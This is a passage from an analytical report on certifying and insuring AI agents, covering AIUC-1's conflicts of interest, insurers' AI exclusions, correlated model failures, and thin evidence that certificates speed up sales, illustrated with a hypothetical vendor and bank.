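The 100% row also shows what a firm like Hartford would earn if it certified the agents and paid the claims itself. It too would gain from loosening in this example, but only if claims stayed below about 67% of premiums. On the original terms, AIUC would gain in the first year at any level of claims.

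Taking away all commission after a bad year works in theory, but it would punish bad luck as well as bad testing. With $10 million in premiums, a single $2 million claim raises claims as a share of premiums by 20 percentage points. AIUC might test carefully all year and still lose $2 million in commission. Basing the commission on a three-year average would be fairer, but it would delay the penalty.

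The last row is the best argument for separation. An insurance arranger with a small base commission and a large share of profits would want strict testing, and it would no longer earn certification fees that reward lenient testing. If AIUC keeps both businesses on those terms, lenient testing brings in an extra $1.2 million in fees and loses it only $150,000 on insurance. Strict testing would pay better only if fees were below $750,000 for every $10 million in premiums. Pellworth pays almost as much for its certificate as for its policy, so fees from a group of similar customers would be far above that ratio.

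Separation would not, however, remove the certifier's incentive to loosen its standard. A stand-alone certifier paid by vendors would still earn $7.2 million with a looser standard, compared with $6 million with a stricter one, and it would have no commission to lose. It would stay strict only if it needed someone else's approval, for example because insurers refused to give discounts for certificates they no longer trusted. Separation therefore works only if at least one insurer is able and willing to reject bad certificates.

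Insurers have had trouble with delegated underwriting before. Transit Casualty, an American insurer, let managing general agents write much of its business and collapsed in 1985. *Failed Promises* (1990), the report of a congressional investigation, criticised how little the company had supervised those agents, who earned commission on volume. State insurance commissioners later wrote a model law under which a carrier must inspect an agent's operations at least twice a year. If the agent controls claims or sets the reserves for them, the agent must also wait five years for its share of interim profits on liability business. These rules are sensible, but the five-year wait applies to profit commission, and most of AIUC's insurance income in the example is base commission.

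### Whether carriers would leave in time

Because the profit commission is so weak, AIUC's reply depends mainly on Kvist's other point, that carriers would leave. How much their departure would hurt AIUC depends on what happened to the certificate afterwards.

Suppose the carriers leave after one year of loose testing. If vendors abandon the certificate too, AIUC makes $9.36 million over two years, well short of the $16 million that strict testing would have brought in. But if vendors keep buying certificates without the insurance, AIUC makes $16.56 million over the same period and is still ahead. It falls behind only in the third year, by a total of $240,000.

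Kvist's threat is therefore most believable while the certificate depends on the insurance. If more buyers ask for the certificate on its own, AIUC will need its carriers less and this protection will weaken.

AIUC also has investors who hope it will be worth far more in ten years. That gives it a good reason to protect its reputation, and a table of one or two years' income leaves out this incentive. But start-ups also have to show growth before they can raise more money, and a 20% jump in customers would impress new investors.

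Carriers could find it hard to notice a gradual decline in the certification standard. Suppose every claim costs $500,000. On $12 million in premiums, a carrier should expect 12 claims a year under the strict standard and about 14 under the looser one. The yearly number typically varies by three or four through chance alone, so the difference would take about eight years to show clearly. A carrier would notice a single catastrophic loss much sooner. Withdrawal is therefore a better defence against recklessness than against a standard that slips a little each year.

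Carriers can look at test results instead of waiting for claims, but test results are also hard to compare over time. An agent's hallucination rate depends on the test set, the evaluator, the model version and the business context, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. If the share of agents that pass rises from 70% to 85%, the agents may have improved or the tests may have become easier. A carrier could find out which by keeping a set of tests that AIUC doesn't control, or by paying someone else to retest a few certified agents each year.

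### Who controls what now

Several outside organisations joined the scheme in 2026, which looks like progress towards independence. But they have very different amounts of power.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes cloud security, announced its part on June 30. It runs the STAR Registry, a public list where technology companies describe their security and privacy controls. Listed companies that also hold an AIUC-1 certificate can now display an "AI Agent Trustmark" there. This may help Corran find certified vendors, but the alliance doesn't test the agents or decide who gets a certificate. It also contributes to the AIUC-1 standard, so it isn't fully independent.

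AIUC has also accredited more auditors. Sensiba lists itself, Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. Before its full accreditation in November, Sensiba had to complete a witness audit, in which the accreditor observes an auditor on a real job. Firms like BDO and Grant Thornton earn nearly all their money elsewhere and would be foolish to risk their reputations over a few AIUC-1 audits. Still, AIUC decides who may audit, runs the technical tests and makes the final decision.

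More auditors also give Pellworth more chances to find a lenient one. Credit rating agencies went through a similar change as Fitch, a smaller agency, won business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, found that the two larger agencies' ratings went up and became worse at predicting defaults.

AIUC could prevent this by choosing the auditor itself. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this approach in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the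 pollution limit, and the factories started polluting less. AIUC already accredits the auditors, so it could assign one to Pellworth and pay that auditor from a common fund. AIUC would still need someone else to recheck its own tests.

AIUC's partnership with the AICPA could change more. Bramwell describes the resulting offering as an independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. It is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy.

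The AICPA changes the SOC 2 criteria through public consultation, as Umesh explains. An accountant who signs a SOC 2 report has to follow the profession's independence rules, and can face discipline or a lawsuit for signing carelessly. If the joint offering works this way for the agent as well as for the company's controls, AIUC will no longer make the final decision on whether an agent passes. If accountants sign only the SOC 2 report and AIUC still tests and certifies the agent, much less will have changed. It is unclear which outcome the pilot will lead to.

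| Arrangement | Who controls the standard | Who tests the agent | Who issues the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 with a Cloud Security Alliance listing | AIUC | AIUC | AIUC |
| AIUC-1 with more audit firms | AIUC | AIUC, while auditors check the vendor's controls | AIUC |
| Joint SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering, in pilot | AICPA for SOC 2, AIUC for AIUC-1 | Unclear | Unclear for the joint result |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO's committees | Nobody, as part of this audit | An accredited certifier |

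Public consultation would make it harder to weaken AIUC-1's written requirements unnoticed. It would protect the tests less, because AIUC-1 has no published pass marks. AIUC could make the standard easier to pass without changing its wording, by trying each attack twice instead of 25 times. Corran therefore needs to know who sets the number of attempts, as well as who writes the standard.

The AICPA's name would also make the certificate less dependent on insurance. That is good for buyers if accountants get real power to fail an agent. If they don't, AIUC will be able to keep offering the certificate without its insurance carriers, and much of the discipline that Kvist described will be lost.

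### Accreditation under ISO rules

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a separate accreditation body checks the certifier. In the United States, that body is often the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). ANAB granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba in May 2025. Accreditation bodies from other countries review ANAB.

ISO's rules also bar accreditation bodies from selling certification. A certifier can't consult on a management system it certifies, and the people who carry out an audit can't make the final decision on the certificate. Similar rules apply to certifiers of products. AIUC's hands-on work with its smallest customer would probably break these rules if AIUC were accredited under them.

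Even under ISO rules, Pellworth would choose and pay its certifier. Certifiers also pay the bodies that accredit them, so accreditation adds oversight of the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. And ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require anyone to test Pellworth's refund tool by attacking it, which is the main reason Corran wanted AIUC-1. A bank that chose ISO certification purely for its independence would get a more independent but less useful assessment.

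AIUC could ask an outside body to accredit it as a product certifier. ISO's rules allow private standards, so AIUC could keep AIUC-1 and its quarterly updates. The rules don't explicitly ban a certifier from selling insurance, but AIUC would have to treat its commissions as a threat to its impartiality and show the accreditor how it controls that threat. The accreditor could look at the AI agents that barely passed, and ask who approved them and whether that person's pay depended on sales.

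Until then, Corran can create some separation itself by hiring a tester that earns nothing from Pellworth, AIUC or the carrier to repeat a sample of AIUC's tests on the refund tool. At $20,000, this would cost 5% of one year's contract with Pellworth. If the new tester gets much worse results, Corran will have learned something important about the agent that every other buyer relying on AIUC-1 would also want to know.

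## Whether insurers should judge AI products themselves, and whether they yet can

Corran could pay a second tester, but the carrier behind Pellworth's policy stands to lose up to $2 million if the agent is bad. Some people therefore think the carrier should do the testing, which could save Pellworth the $50,000 it spends on a certificate. Others think insurers don't yet know enough about AI agents to judge them or price the risk. Many insurers seem to agree, since they have asked for permission to exclude AI from their policies.

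### The argument for required insurance

In a July 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at LawAI, argued for relying on insurers. The essay is about the developers of the most advanced models. Several American bills would have government-licensed private auditors check these companies. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House that month, would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has already passed a law for a pilot with up to five such auditors, whose certification would help a company defend itself in court.

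Like AIUC's critics, Weil objects that the company being examined chooses and pays its examiner. The government could revoke a lenient auditor's licence, but it would need experts who could check the auditor's technical judgements. The bills rely on private auditors largely because the government has too few such experts.

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the customer if it charged too much. It could test the models itself or hire an outside evaluator, who would then answer to a company that loses money when the evaluation is wrong. Because its money would stay at risk all year, the insurer would also have a reason to keep monitoring the models and to insist on repairs. The government would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and apply its usual rules on insurers' solvency and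 conduct.

Weil accepts that this doesn't work for the worst catastrophes. An insurer with $1 billion loses $1 billion whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion, so it has little reason to care about the difference. Weil would therefore keep public oversight of extreme risks, make insurers disclose their risk assessments, and hold them liable for false ones.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, defends the licensed auditors. Its funder, Fathom, developed the licensed-auditor model. The paper points out that the Connecticut and Ohio schemes bar an auditor's staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them. Those rules don't change who picks and pays the auditor. The paper adds that an insurer relying on an audit would still have its own money at risk. This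 point is stronger, because it means a buyer can have both an audit and an insurer's scrutiny.

### How much of this applies to Pellworth

Weil's argument is weaker for ordinary business products, partly for a reason Weil gives. Manufacturers pay UL to test their products, and people still trust the tests because the person who buys a toaster is usually the one it would burn. But an advanced model that goes wrong might attack a company that never bought it.

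Pellworth's agent is more like the toaster. If it promises $900,000 in refunds by mistake, Corran pays, so Corran has a strong reason to demand a difficult test. But the bank also has to be able to tell a difficult test from an easy one, and AIUC-1 has no published pass marks. The agent could also harm people who had no say in the purchase, such as customers whose account details it leaks.

Weil's point about companies that can't pay for the harm they cause applies well to a vendor with $4 million in cash. Corran can put an insurance requirement in its contract, so no new law is needed.

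The cost of testing is a bigger obstacle. A leading AI developer might pay millions in premiums, but Pellworth pays $60,000. If the insurer sets aside 60% for claims, it has $24,000 left for commission, expenses and profit. A $20,000 evaluation would use up most of that. A certificate spreads the cost of testing over every buyer and insurer that accepts it. As a compromise, Pellworth could pay for an evaluation and let the insurer choose the evaluator, which would keep the main advantage of Weil's proposal.

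An insurer also has little reason to look for errors that cause losses below the retention. Its approval is therefore useful evidence about large, covered losses but weak evidence about anything else, where a certificate can still add information.

Some insurers would rather not test AI products at all. Testudo, a start-up that covers companies using generative AI, promised a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Testudo wasn't planning to insure vendors like Pellworth, though a company like Corran might have qualified. An insurer that keeps its limits low and its prices high may make more money by skipping the inspection.

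### Munich Re and Armilla

Several companies sell AI cover after assessing the risk themselves, without AIUC-1. Munich Re, a large German insurer that puts up its own capital, comes closest to what Weil has in mind. It has also owned Hartford Steam Boiler since 2009.

Munich Re has sold its aiSure cover since 2018. According to CSIS, the underwriter and the insured agree on a target, such as an error rate, for a specific use of an AI system, and the policy pays out if the system does worse. In one case, Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance.

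Suppose Pellworth's agent handles 800,000 conversations a year, and the policy pays only if the agent gets more than 1% of them, or 8,000, wrong. In the refund mistake, the agent makes 6,000 false promises, which is 0.75%. If it gets everything else right, it meets its target, and the policy pays nothing toward the $1.2 million loss.

Pellworth could ask for a separate target for refund promises, such as no more than one false promise in 10,000 conversations. The policy would then start to pay after 80 false promises. An agreed number avoids many arguments, but Corran has to check that it covers the mistakes that cost the most.

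Armilla started by evaluating vendors' models and arranging insurance for performance warranties, which promise a stated level of performance. The buyer has to show that the product fell short of that level but doesn't have to prove negligence.

In April 2025, Armilla added a liability policy underwritten by Chaucer and others at Lloyd's of London. Armilla (2025) says it covers legal costs and liabilities when an AI system doesn't perform as intended, including hallucinations and other errors that lead to damages. This is much broader than cover based on an agreed error rate, and it could cover the refund mistake. But it is still liability cover, and the insurer could dispute what the agent was intended to do.

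Armilla also requires ongoing assessments of a model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Like AIUC, it does this work for carriers that bear the loss, so its incentive to be strict depends on its commission terms.

### Harbor and Klaimee

Harbor sells to the companies that run agents, including banks, so its customer here would be Corran. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) describes a system that finds every agent a company runs and measures each one's risk. The system compares each decision an agent makes with the company's rules and blocks any that break them. Harbor measures an agent's risk again whenever its model, tools or data change, and insures the risk that remains.

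This would help with Pellworth's switch to a new model on March 20. Under AIUC-1, ten weeks could pass before the next outside test, but Harbor would measure the new version immediately. Harbor could also stop a false refund promise before a customer saw it, if the bank had written a rule about such promises and the software could recognise one. But Harbor would enforce the mistake in Corran's fee policy if Corran's rules repeated it.

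It is less clear who would pay a claim. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) says that Harbor wants to put "its own money" behind the remaining risk. Harbor has raised $10 million, which also has to pay for staff and software, and five $2 million losses would use it up. Harbor hasn't publicly named a carrier, and Corran should insist on knowing who the carrier is.

Klaimee, a start-up backed by Y Combinator, promises an answer within 24 hours. It scans public information about an AI agent, asks 30 questions about how the company manages it, and runs more than 100 probes for problems such as leaked data and biased answers. It then offers insurance, a certificate and the documents that a buyer's reviewers want. Because Klaimee offers both the insurance and the certificate, it has the same conflict of interest as AIUC if it earns fees from the certificate.

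Pellworth would like to have all this within a day. That is long enough to find an agent that is obviously bad, but far too short to measure the rare errors that worry Corran. Even if an agent passed 100 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, by the same statistical rule that applied to ElevenLabs' tests.

| Seller | What it assesses | How often | Who bears the loss | What the buyer can see |
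|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Performance against an agreed target | Before cover, then against the target | Munich Re | The target, if the vendor shares it |
| Armilla | Quality of the model | Ongoing, with no public schedule | Chaucer and other underwriters | The policy or warranty, if the vendor shares it |
| Harbor | Every agent a company runs | At every change, with each decision checked | No carrier named | Probably most of it, because the buyer is Harbor's customer |
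| Klaimee | Public data, 30 answers and over 100 probes | Before cover, with no public schedule afterwards | No carrier named | A certificate and procurement documents |

The reviewers at Corran would mostly have to ask Pellworth for the assessment, since these sellers don't routinely publish their results. If an insurer found a serious weakness and dealt with it by charging more, the bank would see only that the agent was insured. Weil's disclosure rule would help, and Corran could write a version of it into the contract by requiring Pellworth to hand over any insurer's report.

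### Silent AI cover

Pellworth's older insurance may already include silent AI cover. If its technology errors-and-omissions policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may have to pay for the agent's false promises, even if it priced the policy for ordinary software faults.

Trout and colleagues say that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, as of March 2026, was in silent AI cover like this. It was mostly in cyber, general liability, technology errors-and-omissions, and directors-and-officers policies. AIUC has an interest in this claim because it sells the alternative. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry think the warnings are exaggerated and part of a push to sell new products.

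Insurers seem to know little about how their customers use AI. CSIS reports that a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the market found that underwriters collected little information on it. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in a survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents. These two surveys covered different people and questions, so the gap between them doesn't prove that the underwriters were wrong.

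Silent cover can help Pellworth. Courts often read ambiguous wording in favour of the policyholder, and the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey point out that existing policies pay some AI claims. But Pellworth may have to go to court to find out whether it is covered. CSIS, for example, cites advice to check how a cyber or technology policy defines a "user", because an agent's unauthorised actions may not be covered if the word means only employees and contractors.

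### What the new exclusions remove

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, made three standard exclusions for generative AI available to American insurers. The office is also known as ISO but is unrelated to the body behind ISO/IEC 42001. An insurer can attach any of the exclusions to a policy as an endorsement, a page that changes the policy's terms.

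| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

PropertyCasualty360 (2025) prints the full wording of the forms, each of which says that the insurance "does not apply to" the listed harm "arising out of" generative AI. They define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model" that learned from data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. This definition clearly includes Pellworth's agent. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only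 one of several causes of a loss.

None of the three forms would make much difference to the refund mistake. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damaged property, and Corran lost only money. The forms would matter if the agent falsely told someone that a customer had committed fraud, because defamation counts as personal and advertising injury. They would also matter for an agent that gave dangerous medical advice. But a seller who cites these forms as the reason to insure against wrong refund promises overstates their effect. Klaimee also says that the forms make AI exclusions "the default", but the exclusions are optional.

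The insurer W.R. Berkley has an exclusion that would be much worse for Pellworth. It applies to errors-and-omissions policies and to policies for directors, officers and people who manage employee benefit plans, and it removes cover for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Pellworth's only product is an AI agent, so an errors-and-omissions policy with this exclusion would be nearly useless to it. CSIS objects particularly to the word "alleged", because a defendant could lose its cover if a claimant merely mentioned AI in a lawsuit.

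### How many insurers have used them

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax. Citing *The Information*, CSIS reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

But a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Big I describes Berkley's exclusion as already in use, which makes Berkley the clearest named example of an insurer using one. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the three standard forms, said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Testudo's co-founder had predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately, but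 Testudo sells insurance for the risks the forms exclude.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that a broad AI exclusion makes a policy less attractive now that most businesses use AI. She thought some insurers would charge more for the risk instead of excluding it. Lam argued that exclusions can keep insurers in the market, because an underwriter who can't exclude AI from a policy may refuse to cover the customer at all.

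CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, which compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This is less serious than it looks, because a business doesn't need every policy to cover every risk. If its AI damages a building, it needs only one policy to pay. A count of the risks that no policy covers would be more useful.

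### Cyber insurers go both ways

By late 2026, several cyber insurers had added AI terms to their policies. Coalition moved its AI wording into its basic cyber policy, and Cowbell announced a product with affirmative AI cover in April, according to a blog post on tianpan.co (2026). CFC put explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June. Beazley's underwriters now ask structured questions about how a customer manages AI and make cover conditional on the answers.

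This cover can be narrower than it sounds. AXA XL's endorsement, launched in October 2024, covers problems such as corrupted training data, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. CSIS says it doesn't cover companies that use a service like ChatGPT. Pellworth builds its product on another company's model, so it would need to ask whether it qualified.

Other insurers keep AI in the policy but set a lower limit for it, called a sub-limit. For example, a $5 million cyber policy might pay no more than $250,000 for losses involving AI. Fenwick, a law firm, warns that narrower definitions can also reduce cover, even without an obvious AI exclusion. Corran's lawyers should therefore read the whole policy, even if its first page says it covers AI.

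More exclusions may follow. In July 2026, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting new ones specifically for AI agents.

### Too few claims, and products that keep changing

Insurers are wary partly because they have so few past claims. By a common actuarial rule of thumb, an insurer should rely fully on its own record of how often claims happen only after about 1,082 claims. An insurer covering 500 agents like Pellworth's would see about ten large mistakes a year in total, so it would need more than a century to reach that number. After five years, its own record would get only about a fifth of the weight in its estimate, and the rest would have to come from other evidence.

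AI agents are changing faster than insurers can collect claims data on them. Trout and colleagues say the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. Claims records from two years ago would therefore cover products that few people still use, doing much shorter tasks. Trout and colleagues also say that reliability is improving more slowly than capability.

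The size of a typical loss is also uncertain, though CSIS exaggerates the range. It says that AI systems confidently stating falsehoods have produced losses from C$812 at Air Canada to $1.5 billion at Anthropic, but Anthropic's settlement was about pirated books. CSIS also cites a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, which came from criminals who impersonated executives with AI-generated video, and a $110 million claim against Google, which is not yet a loss. Of these four examples, only Air Canada's is a known loss from a system giving a wrong answer, so there is even less evidence about this kind of loss than CSIS implies.

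Weil replies that insurers have never waited for perfect data. They covered satellite launches before there was any record of satellite losses, and an insurer needs only a price it is willing to commit to. That price can include a large margin for what the insurer doesn't know, and terms such as quarterly retests can deal with some of the change. This is a good answer for one policy with a $2 million limit, but less reassuring for an insurer with 500 such policies.

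### One faulty model behind 500 policies

Insurance works best when losses are independent. A fire in one house usually doesn't cause a fire in another city, so an insurer with thousands of houses can predict its yearly claims fairly well. AI agents can share a cause of failure because many of them run on the same model. Trout and colleagues say that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

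For example, the insurer covering 500 agents pays $1.1 million for each large mistake. At $36,667 per policy, it collects about $18.3 million a year in premiums and expects to pay $11 million in claims.

If the failures are independent, twenty claims in one year would be very unlucky. They would cost $22 million, which a healthy insurer could survive.

Suppose instead that all 500 agents run on one model, and each year there is a 2% chance of a faulty update that makes every agent misread refund policies. The insurer still expects to pay an average of $11 million a year, but it would pay nothing in most years and $550 million in a bad one. That is 30 years of premiums, so the insurer could go bankrupt before paying Corran.

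Real agents would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Pellworth's payment software has a cap that no model can override, and other vendors have different tools and instructions, so one faulty update wouldn't cause them all to fail. Vendors also don't all update on the same day. Nobody knows how much these differences would help, so it is hard for an insurer to decide how much capital to hold.

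CSIS thinks correlated losses are a worse problem for AI insurance than for cyber insurance, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to every company with the same software. But it also mentions the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when one faulty software update disabled computers at companies around the world. Cyber insurers still sell coverage even though they already face some correlated losses.

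### Lower limits and caps

An insurer can reduce its worst case without knowing the exact probability. These figures continue the example in which all 500 agents fail together.

| Terms | Most the insurer pays | Paid for each vendor's $1.2 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million limit for each vendor | $550 million | $1.1 million |
| $250,000 limit for each vendor | $125 million | $250,000 |
| $2 million limit, but $50 million in total for any one model failure | $50 million | $100,000 |
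| $2 million limit, and no more than 50 vendors on any one model | $55 million | $1.1 million for 50 vendors |

Each solution moves some of the loss to somebody else. With a $250,000 limit, Pellworth and Corran have to cover $950,000 between them. With the $50 million cap, Pellworth could truthfully advertise a $2 million policy that would pay only $100,000 in the disaster Corran most fears. Corran should therefore ask whether Pellworth shares any part of its limit with the insurer's other customers.

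Limiting how many vendors an insurer covers on any one model is better for those that get a policy, but the other 450 would have to look for insurance elsewhere. The insurer would also have to know which model each vendor uses and find out when that changes.

*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) proposes combining several types of insurance, including cyber, product liability and performance warranties, with separate total limits for AI losses. This could help with the gaps between policies, but it would need clear rules about which policy pays first. Without them, Corran could be left waiting while several insurers argued.

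### Nuclear insurance as a model

A government can also take on losses that are too big for insurers. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did this for American nuclear power. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, and the government added $500 million above that. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by reactor owners, who all pay towards the costs of a serious accident at any one reactor. The law also limits the owners' total liability.

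CSIS wants Congress to prepare something similar for catastrophic AI losses. Private insurers would pay first, then the AI industry, and the government would pay only for losses above those two layers. CSIS cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues with about $500 million in the private layer and tens of billions in the industry pool. The industry would keep a strong financial reason to prevent accidents, and each company would have a stake in how careful its rivals were.

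Trout (2024) had earlier proposed a government insurance programme for developers whose models need more than a set amount of computing power to train. Developers would pay a risk-based fee for each training run. The fee is meant to make them pay, before any disaster happens, for the danger they create.

The comparison with nuclear power has limits, as CSIS acknowledges. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places, supervised by one agency. AI models are part of millions of business processes, so it could be hard even to establish that thousands of losses had the same cause. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck fought its insurers for years over whether a war exclusion applied to its $1.4 billion claim. A law would have to define an AI catastrophe precisely and specify who decides whether one has happened.

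A backstop also wouldn't help the insurer with 500 agents much. Private insurers would still pay the first $500 million of its $550 million disaster. A backstop might encourage insurers to enter the market by limiting the very worst outcomes, but they would still need caps and reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves) for losses in the hundreds of millions.

### Would withdrawal slow adoption?

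CSIS argues that insurers are becoming the most important regulators of AI in America, mostly by refusing to cover it. Its opening example is from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so most of the tankers stopped carrying the oil. CSIS concludes that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited.

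The same thing could happen to Pellworth on a small scale. If its errors-and-omissions insurer added Berkley's exclusion at the next renewal, Pellworth would break its promise to Corran to keep insurance in place. The bank could suspend the agent until Pellworth found another policy, even if the agent had never made a serious mistake. Such exclusions also give AIUC and Armilla a sales opportunity, because their products become more valuable as older policies cover less.

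But the evidence about AI is weaker than the oil example. A tanker without insurance couldn't dock, while Corran can use an uninsured agent and bear the risk itself. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 corporate insurance decision-makers and found that more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. That shows strong demand for insurance, but not how many would stop using AI without it. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, when most AI cover was silent and the new standard exclusions hadn't yet taken effect.

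CSIS's first recommendation is a shared database of AI incidents, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies could report routine failures anonymously, as pilots do with near misses, and a law would require them to report severe ones. Trout and colleagues want a shared database too. It would help make up for the shortage of claims, since insurers could learn from mistakes like Corran's even when nobody filed one. It might also show how often one faulty model causes trouble for many companies at once, though it wouldn't make the losses less correlated.

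## Evidence on whether certificates and cover speed up sales

Pellworth has to decide whether to spend $110,000 on a certificate and a policy before any such database exists. If Corran is its only large prospect, Pellworth would recover the money only if the bank signed nearly five months sooner. AIUC launched in July 2025, so some vendors should know by now whether their deals close faster, but there appears to be no published figure. The public evidence is mostly vendors' own announcements and a survey that asked a slightly different question. There is better research on older certificates in other markets.

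### Ada and the social media company

Ada, which sells AI customer-service agents, gives the most specific account of a sale. Johnson (2025), in *Can I trust this AI agent?*, writes that one of the world's largest social media platforms tested Ada's agent before committing to it and then deployed it globally. Johnson is Ada's director of legal and privacy, and doesn't name the buyer or say how long its review took.

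The buyer ran its own adversarial tests "on top of" Ada's AIUC-1 certificate, and Ada's account doesn't make clear why. The buyer's engineers may have relied on the certificate for routine questions and gone straight to the attacks that worried them most, which would have saved time. Or they may not have trusted it and repeated the work, in which case it would have saved almost no time.

Either way, the certificate wasn't enough on its own for this buyer. But a huge social media company has plenty of security engineers, while a regional hospital may have nobody who knows how to attack an AI agent. The hospital would probably rely on the certificate more, so certificates could matter more to smaller buyers than Ada's story suggests.

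In March 2026, Ada (2026) announced that its revenue had more than doubled in a year. Ada had its certificate by October 2025, but it could easily have doubled its revenue without one, because business spending on advanced AI was growing even faster in 2025.

### What other vendors have announced

Intercom, which makes the customer-service agent Fin, tells customers that its AIUC-1 certificate is "independent validation" that its AI systems are safe. UiPath, which sells automation software, also holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification. It presents ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence about its governance and AIUC-1 as evidence about how its agents behave. KPMG (2026) announced a certificate for its AI platform aIQ Capture after more than 900 technical tests. The announcement also lists Cursor, which makes a coding agent, as a certified vendor. The accounting software company BlackLine followed in November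 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

| Vendor | Certified product | Other known tie to AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Customer-service agent | Helped to develop the standard |
| Intercom | Customer-service agent | Helped to develop the standard |
| UiPath | Automation agents | None found |
| Fieldguide | Agents for accounting firms | None found |
| Lovable | Agent that builds software | None found |
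| Cursor | Coding agent | None found |
| KPMG | aIQ Capture | Joined the AIUC-1 Consortium |
| BlackLine | Financial operations platform | None found |

All of this shows that vendors want the certificate and advertise it. No before-and-after figure has been found for any of the eight, either for how long deals take to close or for the share of deals won.

In many of the announcements, the vendor claims to be the first in its category to get a certificate. Ada was the first customer-service platform with one, Lovable the first coding agent platform, KPMG the first of the Big Four accounting firms, and BlackLine the first "agentic financial operations platform". Being first is easier in a narrow category. It may still be worth advertising, since a certificate can't distinguish Ada from Intercom once both have one.

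Lovable makes the most open pitch to procurement teams. The Next Web reported that the company announced its certificate along with two other features. Every app published on Lovable now has a security page showing which protections are on, and an app's users can connect it to their own accounts with their own permissions. The Next Web observed that none of this improves the code, but all of it makes an app "easier to buy".

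Combining the certificate with security pages is sensible for Lovable's customers, but if sales to large companies jump next year, nobody will be able to tell how much of the increase came from each. Lovable had already reached $500 million in annualised revenue without the certificate, mainly from consumers and professionals buying for themselves. The company made no claim about sales in its post about the certificate.

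KPMG may have different reasons for seeking a certificate. It has little need for a start-up to vouch for it, but it sells assurance services. In the announcement, AIUC's Rajiv Dattani spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". The certificate could be more useful to KPMG for entering a new line of business than for selling aIQ Capture.

The best argument in these announcements that certificates help sales is that companies with experienced sales teams keep paying for them. Those teams presumably hear what buyers ask for and would notice if nobody cared. However, the price is tiny for most of these companies. Lovable, at $500 million a year, takes in $100,000 in less than two hours, so it could buy a certificate without much evidence that it would help, which Pellworth can't afford to do.

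Renewals would be more informative than first purchases. AIUC's earliest customers should have had to decide by now whether to pay again, after a year of deals with the certificate. If 95% of them renewed, that would be good evidence that the certificate helps with something, but if only half did, Pellworth shouldn't pay for one. AIUC knows the renewal rate but doesn't appear to have published it.

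### Who says that it works

Nearly everyone who says that certificates help sales earns money from them or has invested in AIUC. Labenz, Emergence and Friedman are investors, though Friedman's account of nervous customers at GitHub is firsthand. The law firm Orrick has AIUC as a client and, according to KPMG's announcement, helped develop the standard.

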